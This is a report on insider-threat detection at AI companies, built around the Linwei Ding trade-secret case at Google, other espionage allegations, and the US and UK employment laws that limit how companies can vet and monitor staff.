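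His motives would have been hard for continuous vetting to detect, because credit reports and arrest records don't show them. He objected to the government's politics, wanted citizenship of the other country and said he did not need money.

User activity monitoring probably has a lower hit rate for staff who work alongside the monitoring programme than for the volunteers and simulated insiders in the trials, because these staff are likely to know more than their colleagues about what it records and what analysts look for. Nobody seems to have measured their hit rate, but a trial could do so by having members of the monitoring team play the insiders. In the meantime, an employer can have a separate office review that team's activity and can limit how much secret material the team sees.

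## What insider cases at AI companies show

Most tests of monitoring software did not involve a real insider. Google was using similar controls on its staff when Linwei Ding, a software engineer, copied more than a thousand confidential files about the computers it uses to train AI. His trial in January 2026 revealed an unusual amount about what the company recorded, what it noticed and how long it took to act.

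No court has found that a foreign intelligence service recruited Ding. He was trying to start a business in China, and the judge later overturned the part of his conviction that concerned the Chinese government. Much of the account below comes from prosecutors. The jury's verdict supports their central claim that he stole trade secrets, but not necessarily every detail.

### What Google was recording

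According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), Google logged the files that employees sent to services such as Google Drive and Dropbox, their badge scans, and the network addresses from which they logged in. Software and analysts checked this data for signs of trouble. If an employee's badge opened a door in one place while their account logged in from another, the system would generate an "Impossible Location Signal" and alert the security team. Google told staff to report remote work abroad, and it automatically limited network access from China, North Korea and Iran. Google nominally had many of the monitoring and access controls that the FBI lacked when Robert Hanssen was spying.

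Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on software that helps graphics chips run AI programs efficiently in its data centres. His job allowed him to read confidential documents about the chips and the systems that join thousands of them into one supercomputer. Copying those documents to a private account was a warning sign, but opening them was not.

### Two companies in China

Ding began talking to a recruiter in China in August 2020, according to The Wire China, which followed the trial. The recruiter put him in touch with six companies there, but little came of it. In May 2022 he had a video call with Yuan Ye, the chairman of a Beijing start-up called Rongshu. On 21 May he uploaded 129 files to a personal Google account, and over the next two months he brought the total to nearly 600.

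He copied text and screenshots from Google's internal pages into the notes application on his work laptop, then converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those. Prosecutors said this helped him avoid immediate detection, presumably because Google's filters were less likely to match the new files to the originals.

In June Rongshu offered to make Ding its chief technology officer for 100,000 yuan a month (about $14,800), plus a bonus and shares. In August Yuan asked him to tell Rongshu's engineers about Google's internal library. Ding replied that the documents were confidential, but that what a person knew was no longer confidential once they had left the job. He was in China from 29 October 2022 to 25 March 2023, and met investors on Rongshu's behalf while he still worked for Google, which he never told about the role.

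Ding left Rongshu in late April 2023, and the first series of uploads ended on 2 May. By 30 May he was running his own start-up, Zhisuan, and applying to MiraclePlus, a Chinese programme that trains and funds new companies. Zhisuan planned to build software for coordinating large numbers of AI chips, which was similar to his work at Google.

Prosecutors told the jury that Ding had invented a reference from a Google vice-president who had never met him. They said he set up an email account in the man's name, and that he downloaded a voice-changing program to his work laptop the day before MiraclePlus was due to call the supposed referee. It is unclear whether the call took place. MiraclePlus accepted him, and on 24 November he presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing. The next day MiraclePlus published a biography of him that described his work at Google.

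### Three weeks in December

On 2 December 2023, while still in China, Ding uploaded 66 more files to a second personal account, and this time Google noticed. Some of the files contained information about its employees, so the security team worried that he might be leaving and planning to take colleagues with him.

Bradley Fuller, a senior investigator at Google, called Ding by video on 8 December, when it was 9 a.m. in California and 1 a.m. in China. Fuller later testified that the room was very dark and that he had the impression Ding was not in the office. Ding said that he had saved the files as evidence of his work, and that he had no other job and was not looking for one. He signed a statement that he had deleted all the confidential material he held, and Fuller closed the case.

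On the day of the call, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at his office in California, as the same person had on 4 and 6 December. Ding had asked the colleague, a former intern, to make it look as if he was at work. The Impossible Location Signal was meant to catch combinations like a badge scan in California and a login from China. The published accounts do not mention whether Google received such a signal. It might not have if, for example, Ding had made his connection appear to come from the United States.

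On 14 December he booked a one-way ticket to Beijing for 7 January. He copied the stolen files from his cloud account to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned on 26 December, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. On 29 December Google received a tip about the Beijing presentation, then cut off his network access, locked his laptop, searched his past activity and found the earlier uploads. Camera footage showed the colleague scanning his badge. Google's security staff collected the laptop on 4 January 2024, and the FBI searched his home two days later, the day before his flight.

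More than 19 months had passed since the first upload. As with Hanssen's searches for his own name, the evidence was in the employer's logs, but nobody had acted on it. Google seems to have needed no more than a few days to find the files once it looked. A search of Ding's upload history on 8 December would probably have found them before he moved them to his own computer, though it would not have prevented the original copying.

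Fuller knew much less than later readers of the case. He knew of 66 files and had heard a plausible explanation, since an engineer might well want a record of his own work. No published figure shows how many such alerts Google handles or how many turn out to be innocent, so nobody outside the company can work out their predictive value. But an investigator can read one person's upload history quickly and discreetly, without having decided that the person is a thief.

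The signed statement should not have reassured anyone, because a thief who wanted to be left alone would be about as likely to sign it as an innocent employee. Its value is mostly legal, since prosecutors can later use a false statement as evidence of deceit.

### Which signs were open to Google

| Sign | Where Google could have seen it | When Google noticed | What Google did |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 files uploaded, May 2022 to May 2023 | Its own logs | About 29 December 2023 | Told the FBI within days |
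| Five months in China, 2022 to 2023 | Probably its login records | Not known | Not known |
| Voice-changing program, August 2023 | Ding's work laptop | Apparently not before the investigation | Nothing at the time |
| Work for Zhisuan | The public presentation and biography of November 2023 | 29 December, after a tip | Cut off his access |
| 66 files uploaded on 2 December | Its own logs | By 8 December | Questioned him and closed the case |
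| False badge scans, 4 to 8 December | Cameras, badge scans and login records | About 29 December | Questioned the colleague |
| Work for Rongshu and messages about it | Mostly private messages | Apparently only on investigation | Nothing at the time |
| One-way ticket to Beijing | Private booking | Apparently only on investigation | Nothing at the time |

The published accounts of the case don't mention drinking, debts or unexplained wealth, which are familiar warning signs. A long stay in China and talks with recruiters would have been weak signs in an engineer who grew up there and still had ties to the country, because many innocent colleagues would show them too.

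The false badge scans were a much better sign, and at least one colleague knew about them. The Pentagon's list includes a similar sign, false witness signatures for the destruction of documents. An employee hiding an unapproved holiday might also ask a friend to scan a badge, so the request does not prove theft. But a colleague can report it without guessing at the employee's motives, so it is a good candidate for a company's own short list of warning signs.

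### The defence and the verdict

Ding's lawyers told the jury that being a bad employee is not a crime. They said he took notes to help him remember his work, as he had since his first day, and that leaving a large company to found a small one is normal in Silicon Valley. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he had sent the alleged secrets to anyone or opened the files after uploading them.

The defence also attacked Google's security. Prosecutors relied on 105 of the 1,255 documents Ding uploaded, saying these contained trade secrets. In its closing argument, reported in Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026), the defence said that more than 160,000 employees could open many of the 105 and that some had no confidentiality notice. But the indictment describes access as restricted to staff whose duties related to the subject.

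The disagreement matters for finding an insider as well as for defining a trade secret. The sign from the earlier example would flag about two innocent people if only 40 people could have opened a leaked document, and about 8,000 if 160,000 could have.

The jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. An FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. To prove those charges, prosecutors had to show that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. According to Courthouse News, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled before the trial that they did not have to show that the government had arranged the theft. The conviction therefore does not establish that a foreign government recruited him.

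To show intent, prosecutors cited Ding's application to a Shanghai talent programme, through which the Chinese state rewards people who bring expertise home. They also cited his hope of working with two state-controlled organisations. But this evidence dated from late 2023, months after the uploads for which they charged him.

On 20 August 2026, US judge Chhabria acquitted former Google engineer Ding of economic espionage, but Ding's theft convictions stood. Chhabria found no indication that Ding's colleagues in China had links to the government, and wrote that by late 2023 Ding had merely "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

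On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year in prison less one day, followed by two years of supervised release. The usual range was zero to six months, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding*, but Chhabria thought this did not reflect how serious the theft was. Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement. He must also pay Google more than $189,000. Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) gives his fine as $2,500, but Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives it as $25,000.

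The Justice Department is appealing against the acquittal, according to KSAT's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing against his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October 2026 the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three related firms. Prosecutors said a MiraclePlus affiliate agreed to invest in return for 7% of Zhisuan, but MiraclePlus denies investing, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* (2026).

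### The charges over secrets taken to Iran

On 19 February 2026 the FBI arrested three engineers in San Jose, California: Samaneh Ghandali, her sister Soroor Ghandali, and Samaneh's husband, Mohammadjavad Khosravi. Breached.company (2026), a security blog, summarised the indictment. The charges are allegations, and the law presumes all three innocent.

Prosecutors say both sisters worked at Google and then moved to another technology company, while Khosravi worked at a third company, which the indictment calls Company 2. The three allegedly sent hundreds of files, including Google secrets about the security of mobile processors, to channels on an outside messaging service, each labeled with one defendant's first name.

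Google's systems allegedly detected Samaneh Ghandali's activity in August 2023, and the company withdrew her access. She then signed a statement saying she had not shared Google's confidential information with outsiders. According to the indictment, the statement was false, and she and Khosravi soon searched online for how to delete messages and how long phone companies keep them.

The couple then allegedly began photographing screens instead of transferring files. On the night before they left for Iran in December 2023, Samaneh Ghandali allegedly photographed about 24 screens on Khosravi's work computer. Prosecutors say the pictures were opened on one of her devices in Iran.

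If this account is accurate, Google acted faster on Samaneh Ghandali than it did on Ding four months later. But Google could not protect secrets held by Khosravi's employer, Company 2, and photographing a document leaves no record of a file transfer. Company 2's logs might show which documents Khosravi opened, but they would look normal if his job gave him reason to open them. The same problem arises when spies memorise documents, as Walter Kendall Myers and Ana Montes did for Cuba.

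The three defendants are reportedly charged with conspiracy, trade-secret theft and obstruction, but not economic espionage. Prosecutors therefore do not have to prove that the defendants meant to help the Iranian government, and a conviction would not establish that Iranian intelligence had recruited them.

### How a recruited employee might differ

Ding's ambitions made him easier to catch than a recruited employee would be. To raise money, he had to tell investors about his experience at Google, and the tip that exposed him came from a public presentation. An agent of a foreign service would have no reason to give one. Without the tip, Google would have had only the alert about 66 files, which it had already dismissed.

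People who steal for a new employer tend to leave. In 2020 a court sentenced Anthony Levandowski, an engineer on Google's self-driving cars, to 18 months in prison for taking trade secrets when he left for Uber (Rosenblatt, 2020, *Ex-Uber exec gets 18-month prison term for trade theft from Google*). A company can look for such thieves by checking what employees copied before they resigned. But a foreign intelligence service usually wants its agent to stay. Google's investigator asked Ding whether he was planning to leave. That was a sensible question for someone suspected of planning to change jobs, but an employee recruited as a spy could truthfully answer no.

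An employee working for a foreign service might also show signs that Ding did not. A handler might ask for information outside the employee's field, and payments might show up as unexplained wealth. Ding mostly took material related to his own work and was looking for investors, so his case provides little evidence about either sign. He also took designs for chips and data centres rather than model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model and let anyone who copies them run it. Someone copying weights might leave quite different traces.

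Court records are a poor substitute for the official reviews of Aldrich Ames and Hanssen. To win a trade-secret case, prosecutors must show that the company took reasonable measures to protect its information, so they had a reason to present Google's controls favourably, and Ding's lawyers had a reason to present them as weak. No inspector general interviewed Ding's colleagues about what they had seen or compared his uploads with those of innocent engineers. Companies do not have to publish reviews of this kind, and they may prefer to dismiss a suspect quietly.

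No court has found that a foreign intelligence service recruited the employee in any of these cases. This is weak evidence about how often recruitment happens at companies building the most advanced AI. A successful agent would not appear in court records, and a company and the FBI might have reasons to keep a case secret even after discovering an agent.

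## Which signs a private AI company can use

A government can require a clearance for access to its secrets and make clearance holders declare their debts, travel and foreign friends. An AI company has only an employer's powers. It can write rules into its contracts, monitor its own computers and dismiss employees, but it can't look into their bank accounts, and the law limits what it may ask them. California law matters most, because most of the companies building the most advanced models are headquartered there.

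On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's security staff found a suspected spy device in the company's offices, a thumb-sized recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. Executives used the room for leadership meetings and for briefing government officials, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026). On 9 October the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at the company, and prosecutors charged him with illegally intercepting conversations. He has pleaded not guilty. His lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character" and noted that prosecutors had not accused him of stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent, according to Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*. The charge therefore doesn't establish whether a foreign service recruited him, but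 the allegations give some idea of which signs an AI company can see.

### Money in a well-paid workforce

Aldrich Ames's spending stood out because his colleagues knew roughly what a CIA officer earned. Spending is a weaker sign at AI companies because many employees own shares in their employer, and an engineer who pays cash for a house has most likely sold some of them. OpenAI and Anthropic are each expected to seek a valuation of more than $1 trillion when they go public.

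The company knows what it has paid an employee and may know which shares the employee has sold. But this information helps only if the employee spends more than those sums. An engineer who had made $3 million from shares could spend $2.5 million, the amount Ames may have received, without appearing to live beyond their means. The company also can't see an inheritance, a spouse's income or a foreign account.

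Foreign states pay some technology workers to spy. In 2022 a jury found Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, guilty of spying for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors said he had sold private information about users critical of the kingdom for hundreds of thousands of dollars, Mint reported. An employer can't trace such payments through the banks, as investigators with legal powers can.

Debt is easier to check. Under the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act, an employer may get a credit report on an employee only after notifying them in a separate document and getting their written permission. Before acting against the employee because of the report, it must give them a copy and a summary of their rights. California bars employers from using credit reports for most jobs. But its exceptions include managers and people with access to trade secrets that the company takes reasonable steps to protect,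 so an AI company could probably check many of its researchers. Federal law also forbids firing an employee solely because of a bankruptcy.

These checks are unlikely to find spies. About a third of known American spies had trouble with debt, but nobody has measured how many innocent AI researchers do. A confidential counselling service would probably be more useful, since Robert Hanssen said he would have used one for his money problems if he had trusted it.

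### Foreign ties in an international workforce

About 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. Even if every spy among these researchers had a foreign background, such a background would be only about 1.4 times as common among the spies as among their innocent colleagues.

The law also restricts the use of nationality. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers with at least 15 staff to discriminate by national origin. It has an exception for jobs that a federal statute or presidential order makes subject to national security requirements, but a company can't create such a requirement itself. The Immigration and Nationality Act bars most employers from discriminating by citizenship status when they hire or dismiss people. This ban protects citizens, refugees, people with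 asylum and many permanent residents, but not people on temporary work visas. Employers may still treat people differently by citizenship status when a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it.

Export rules sometimes require a company to restrict what foreign employees can access, because releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. But the rules treat permanent residents like citizens. Alfozan had been a permanent resident since September 2020, according to an FBI complaint described in The AZB's *FBI Arrests Former OpenAI Engineer Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device*. A company that restricted only the people covered by the export rules would not have restricted him.

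A better approach is to make all staff declare the same facts, wherever they were born. These could include outside jobs and advisory roles, money from foreign governments or organisations those governments control, and foreign trips with company devices. The warning sign would be a failure to declare any of these, as it is with government employees' foreign contacts.

Such a rule would also help employees who don't realise that a spy has approached them. Roman Rozhavsky, who runs the FBI's counterintelligence division, says foreign services now use online consulting firms and AI-generated personas. According to the law firm Steptoe's summary of his account, they may begin by asking for a harmless research paper, then move on to company secrets. An engineer who declares the consulting work at the start gives the security team a chance to investigate the client.

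The rule might also have applied to Alfozan. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* reports that he was often in touch with a member of the Saudi royal family who wanted to hire him for an AI business starting up in the kingdom. Many engineers receive job offers from abroad, so the contact alone would be a weak sign, but a company could reasonably require staff to report offers from foreign officials or ruling families.

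A rule that applies to everyone can still break discrimination law if it disadvantages one national group much more than others and the company can't show that the job requires it. Asking employees about paid work for a foreign ministry is easier to defend than asking whether they call their parents in Shanghai.

### Dissent and private troubles

About 28% of known American spies had a grievance among their motives, but open dissent is too common at AI companies to help much in identifying spies. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". If one AI employee in 1,000 were a spy and signing had nothing to do with spying, about one signer would be a spy, the same as in any other group of 1,100 AI employees. A careful spy might avoid signing, in which case a signature would count slightly in an employee's favour.

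Some employees who criticize their AI company have been warning about spies. Five people told Reuters that OpenAI staff had raised concerns about its security before it launched ChatGPT in 2022. In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher there, wrote an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", according to NDTV, which carried the Reuters report. If a company treated complaints as a sign of disloyalty, it would investigate some of the people most worried about espionage.

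Several laws protect dissent, within limits. The National Labor Relations Act protects most private-sector employees who act together over pay and working conditions, whether or not they have a union. It excludes supervisors, and it may not cover a letter about the future of AI that is unrelated to the signatories' own jobs. California also forbids employers from controlling employees' political activities or using the threat of dismissal to influence them.

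California's frontier AI law of 2025, Senate Bill 53, adds protection for employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against them for reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is a breach of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public arising from a catastrophic risk. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, their own managers or a colleague with the power to investigate. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. The act doesn't list journalists among the protected recipients. California's general whistleblower law covers employees in any role who report to the authorities what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law.

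Whistleblower protections affect how a company should interpret downloads. A safety researcher who gathers test results for the attorney general may set off the same alert as a thief. Federal trade-secret law also gives immunity to people who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. A lawyer should therefore consider whether an employee may be a whistleblower before security staff confront them.

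Staff may also suspect that a company is using its security rules against critics. OpenAI recently dismissed three researchers after investigating alleged breaches of its rules on sensitive information. The researchers disputed the circumstances and worried about employees' ability to discuss AI safety, The AZB reported. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but employees who think security investigations punish dissent will have less reason to report a colleague.

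Private troubles are no more useful to a company as warning signs than opinions are. The Americans with Disabilities Act generally bars employers from asking employees about disabilities or requiring medical examinations unless the job makes this necessary. The Act may protect an employee with alcoholism, but the employer can still discipline them for being drunk at work. A manager who notices heavy drinking can offer help without opening a security file.

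Specific conduct is better evidence than attitude. A company can investigate an employee who fakes badge scans, lies to an investigator or keeps reading files after being ordered to stop, whatever that employee thinks about AI.

### Access to code, meetings and model weights

Companies have the most freedom to use records from their own computers. Federal wiretapping law generally allows monitoring with consent, which employers usually obtain through workplace policies. The California Consumer Privacy Act, which has fully covered employees' data since 2023, requires larger companies to tell staff what they collect and why, and to collect and use only what is reasonably necessary and proportionate.

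Copying model weights off the company's protected servers should be one of the best signs available. The files are usually very large, and few people need a copy elsewhere. If the company has already limited who can move them, alerts on such attempts should produce few false alarms.

Code and research notes are harder to monitor. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access could see details of projects unrelated to their own work, five people told Reuters. In a system like this, reading outside one's field is normal, so it is a weak sign of spying. OpenAI replied that the repository does not contain model weights and that it keeps much of its most sensitive work elsewhere under strict controls. The complexity of the code may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search it quickly. Innocent engineers use agents too, so opening many files will become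 a less reliable sign of spying.

The allegations against Alfozan show how much depends on having a lead. Over about a month ending on 16 September, he allegedly used a workplace AI tool to ask about meeting rooms and calendars. He also looked for internal documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and about who was likely to meet Saudi ministers, according to the court filing. Security cameras recorded him near the conference room nearly a dozen times in September, according to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026).

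Before staff found the recorder, an alert for every question about a meeting room would have been almost useless, because office workers ask such questions all the time. The question about ministers was more unusual but could have had an innocent explanation. Once the recorder was found, investigators could look for someone who had studied the rooms and spent time near the one where it was hidden. The company also found an unattended bag that allegedly held Alfozan's wallet and a similar device. OpenAI says its own models helped identify him.

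OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. That is reassuring about its files, but someone with a microphone can record secrets without opening a file, so companies also have to search meeting rooms and control who uses them.

### Lie detectors and outside investigators

The federal Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 generally bars private employers from giving lie detector tests to applicants and employees, according to the Department of Labor's *Fact Sheet #36* (2008). A company may still request a polygraph while investigating a specific economic loss, such as theft or industrial espionage, if the employee had access to the property and the company has reasonable grounds to suspect that person. The company must explain those grounds in writing before the test. It may not force anyone to take the test, and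 it needs other evidence before punishing someone who refuses or fails.

The exception roughly fits the statistics on polygraphs, because a failed test means more when an investigation has already narrowed the list of suspects. A company can also leave the matter to the authorities. Under federal regulations published in the eCFR, an employer who reports a theft does not break the ban if the police then decide to test an employee.

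A company may instead pay an outside firm to investigate someone's character or way of life. California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA) normally requires written notice, the person's permission and a chance to request a copy of the report. These advance requirements do not apply when the employer already suspects the employee of wrongdoing. The Fair Credit Reporting Act has a similar exemption for misconduct investigations, but an employer that punishes someone as a result must give that person a summary of the findings. These laws therefore make routine screening harder than investigating a particular suspicion.

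In Britain, the Equality Act 2010 treats nationality as part of race, so a rule aimed at foreign citizens is generally unlawful unless an exception, such as national security, applies. British and EU data protection law requires employers to have a lawful and proportionate reason for monitoring. They can rarely rely on consent, because employees may not feel free to refuse. Employers also usually have to assess the privacy risks before starting intrusive monitoring. In Germany, employers with a works council also need its agreement before introducing monitoring software.

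### What AI companies say they do

OpenAI's training includes a story about a spy who befriended an employee at a San Francisco playground and kept asking about work. The company tells staff not to wear its logo outside the office, to use laptop privacy screens on public transport and to wipe whiteboards, and it warns them about seduction. Anthropic and Google have given staff similar warnings, according to Mint. This training may help employees recognise a recruiter, but it does less to help them spot a colleague who has been recruited.

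The companies have also hired specialists. MSPoweruser's *OpenAI now hires investigators to crack down on leakers from inside* reported that by early 2024 OpenAI was advertising for an investigator to develop warning signs, combine data from different sources and work discreetly with its legal and personnel departments. In November 2026 OpenAI was seeking a senior investigator with counterintelligence skills. Anthropic has a national security advisory council whose members include David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA, according to The Straits Times' *Help wanted*. Saxena's *Google, OpenAI Scrutinise Staff Amid Fear of China Spying* reported that Google and OpenAI had stepped up their vetting of staff and applicants by 2024.

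Anthropic described its controls on model weights in May 2025, when it adopted stricter security for a new model. Two people had to authorise access to the weights, and the company limited how quickly data could leave its systems. But the security standard it was applying covered only basic insider risk, and explicitly excluded sophisticated insiders and those working for a state.

In August 2026, OpenAI reassigned a quarter of its production engineers to improve its security infrastructure, one person told Reuters. The company says it now reviews its internal tools regularly and has restricted access to sensitive work. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April, wrote that the leaders of AI companies "can't sacrifice velocity for security" in such a close race.

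These precautions show that the companies take the threat more seriously than some did in 2024. That year, the former Justice Department official John Carlin said that smaller firms he had advised "just haven't thought about it at all" (Axios, *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle*, 2024). But the companies' statements describe precautions and give no figures for alerts, false alarms or confirmed cases.

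### What RAND recommends

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the research organisation RAND, is the best-known guide to protecting advanced models. It defines five levels of security, from basic precautions to defence against the most capable states. According to RAND's newsletter, the report's recommendations for immediate action include reducing the number of people who can access the weights, starting insider threat programmes and hiring outsiders to imitate attackers. These measures reinforce one another, because an alert about copied weights is much more informative if only 20 people could have copied them.

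Research ideas are harder to protect because a good technique may be simple enough to explain in a short conversation. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, extend the five levels to the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. The experts they consulted thought that even the least capable adversaries could plausibly exploit people and weak procedures.

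Their main answer is compartmentalisation, which means dividing up information, staff and computer systems so that fewer people know a whole secret. Level three includes formal classification of data and an insider threat programme, which they think a company could adopt without changing fundamentally. Levels four and five include vetting to government standards and limits on researchers' travel and communications.

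In their RAND report, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out what protection against a given adversary would probably require and leave companies to decide whether it is worthwhile. They do not say that every company should reach the top levels. Compartments would slow research that depends on people sharing ideas. But innocent staff would also read outside their own projects less often, which would make such reading a better warning sign.

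### What help the government offers

The FBI says it is ready to work with companies on economic espionage, and Steptoe advises companies to decide in advance when they would call the FBI. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center offers industry the same short reporting list that it recommends to government employers. The nominee to lead the centre called the organisation a "critical touch point for private industry" in written answers to the Senate Intelligence Committee (2025).

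Companies may get more direct help under the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Issued in June, it gave defence, energy and intelligence officials 120 days to form partnerships with willing companies to help secure the most advanced AI. These may include sharing intelligence about threats and "assisting with personnel vetting". The memorandum does not define that assistance or give companies new powers over their staff.

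Security clearances are only a partial answer, because an employee needs a government sponsor to get one. A company can't get clearances for its whole research staff just because its model weights are valuable.

### The argument over vetting

Tom Lyons, a former CIA officer who co-founded an organisation that helps companies resist economic espionage, makes the most direct case for stronger checks. In *Written Testimony* to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Lyons (2026) said that a company has no way to know whether a new employee is drawing a second salary from a programme linked to the Chinese military. He wants Congress to give technology companies the authority to check employees for foreign influence, and to override state laws that hinder these checks. His main example of such a law is ICRAA, because he thinks a candidate should not see a counterintelligence assessment.

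Secrecy protects sources and methods, but it also prevents an innocent candidate from correcting a mistake. The investigation of Brian Kelley showed how long a mistake can last when investigators are confident. Lyons himself says that Congress should target the Chinese party-state instead of Chinese people. He also says that many researchers don't know who is behind a recruitment programme, which is a good reason to ask people openly about outside funding before treating it as evidence of disloyalty.

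Others favour more government involvement because companies alone can't match a foreign state. Thiergart (2026) says in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* that some of its requirements may ultimately need government help. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national programme that would cover personnel as well as hardware, software and buildings.

Opponents mainly fear that vetting will turn into exclusion by nationality. Writing about research grants, the Federation of American Scientists argued that rejecting people because of their affiliations can push them and their ideas towards foreign rivals. Critics also point to the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme against Chinese economic espionage that ran from 2018 to 2022. An expert quoted by Marine Corps Times said investigators used nationality, affiliation and co-authorship in place of evidence of risk, and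 sometimes mistook old ties for active partnerships.

The fear of exclusion has some basis. Trump administration officials floated barring foreign employees from the most advanced models, but industry objections kept the idea out of a June 2026 executive order. On 12 June the Commerce Department began requiring a licence for any foreign person to use two new Anthropic models. Anthropic couldn't screen users by nationality, so it suspended access for everyone, including its own foreign employees, until the department lifted the controls on 30 June.

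Just Security proposes a compromise that matches the depth of vetting to an employee's access. Most staff would need only checks of their immigration status and of official lists of restricted people. Those who use unreleased models or test them for dangerous capabilities would also answer questions about travel, business and other contacts abroad. The few who could move model weights or switch off a model's safeguards would face the closest scrutiny, including continuous vetting. The government could give the company a recommendation about access without sharing sensitive intelligence.

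The case for vetting is strongest when it covers only the employees who could move the model weights. If 30 people in a company of 3,000 could do so, a sign with a 5% false alarm rate would flag one or two innocent people, compared with about 150 across the whole staff. The company could investigate so few people properly and give them a chance to reply. Even so, vetting shouldn't replace limits on access, since Ames, Hanssen, Ana Montes and Nathan Laatsch all held clearances. Employees would also need some way to appeal a government recommendation, or a company could end someone's career on evidence that nobody outside the government had tested.

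### An undeclared role and a rise in downloads

Suppose an AI company with 3,000 staff requires everyone to declare outside work. A colleague notices that a foreign start-up lists one of the company's engineers as a technical adviser, a role the engineer has not declared. The security team finds that, over the past month, the engineer's downloads have risen from about 50 documents a week to 250 a week.

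Both signs have ordinary explanations. The engineer might have forgotten the form and joined a new project. Suppose each sign is ten times as common among spies as among other staff, and one employee in 1,000 is a spy. Either sign alone would raise the chance that the engineer is a spy to about 1%, and both would raise it to about 9% if the signs were independent. The signs may not be independent, because someone planning an ordinary career move might both take on advisory work and save old notes. The evidence justifies a day of discreet checking but is far too weak for an accusation.

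An analyst should begin by preserving the logs and finding out what the documents were, whether the engineer's work had changed and whether any files had left the company's systems. The search should also cover the period before downloads rose. Google closed its first inquiry into Linwei Ding without finding uploads that had begun 19 months earlier. The analyst should then run the same search on several colleagues with similar jobs. If their downloads rose too, the cause is probably a deadline or a new AI tool.

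| What the check finds | Proportionate response |
|---|---|
| The downloads fit the engineer's work and no files have left | Ask for a late declaration of the advisory role, check it for conflicts of interest and close the security inquiry |
| The downloads don't fit the work, but no files have left | Temporarily limit access to the files concerned and ask the engineer about the downloads and the role |
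| Files are in a personal account, with no sign of concealment or a foreign state | Block further transfers, have a lawyer consider whistleblower protection, secure the files and interview the engineer |
| There is evidence of concealment, direction by a foreign official or an attempt to copy weights | Protect the weights at once, preserve the evidence and call the FBI before interviewing the engineer |

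In an interview, the company should ask who arranged the advisory role, who pays for it and what the start-up has requested. It can check the answers against contracts and the engineer's assignments. It should ask anyone with an undeclared role the same questions, and should not ask about birthplace or relatives.

In the most serious cases, it makes sense to call the FBI before interviewing the engineer, because an interview can warn a spy. Ding moved stolen files to his own computer after Google questioned him, and Samaneh Ghandali allegedly searched for ways to delete messages after signing her statement. Agents may want the company to leave some of the engineer's access in place while they gather evidence. The company can discuss that, but it should not leave the engineer with access to model weights to help an investigation.

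The company's referral to the FBI should include the logs, the company's rules, the results for the comparison group and any innocent explanations the company has not ruled out. The company should separate what it knows from what it suspects. The FBI can then seek bank and communications records that the company has no power to demand.

If the inquiry clears the engineer, the company should restore any access it withdrew and record the explanation, so that the next analyst doesn't repeat the inquiry. The CIA employee who proved in 1988 that suspicious money was an inheritance still lost sensitive work. If a company treats people this way, its staff will have good reason to declare as little as possible.
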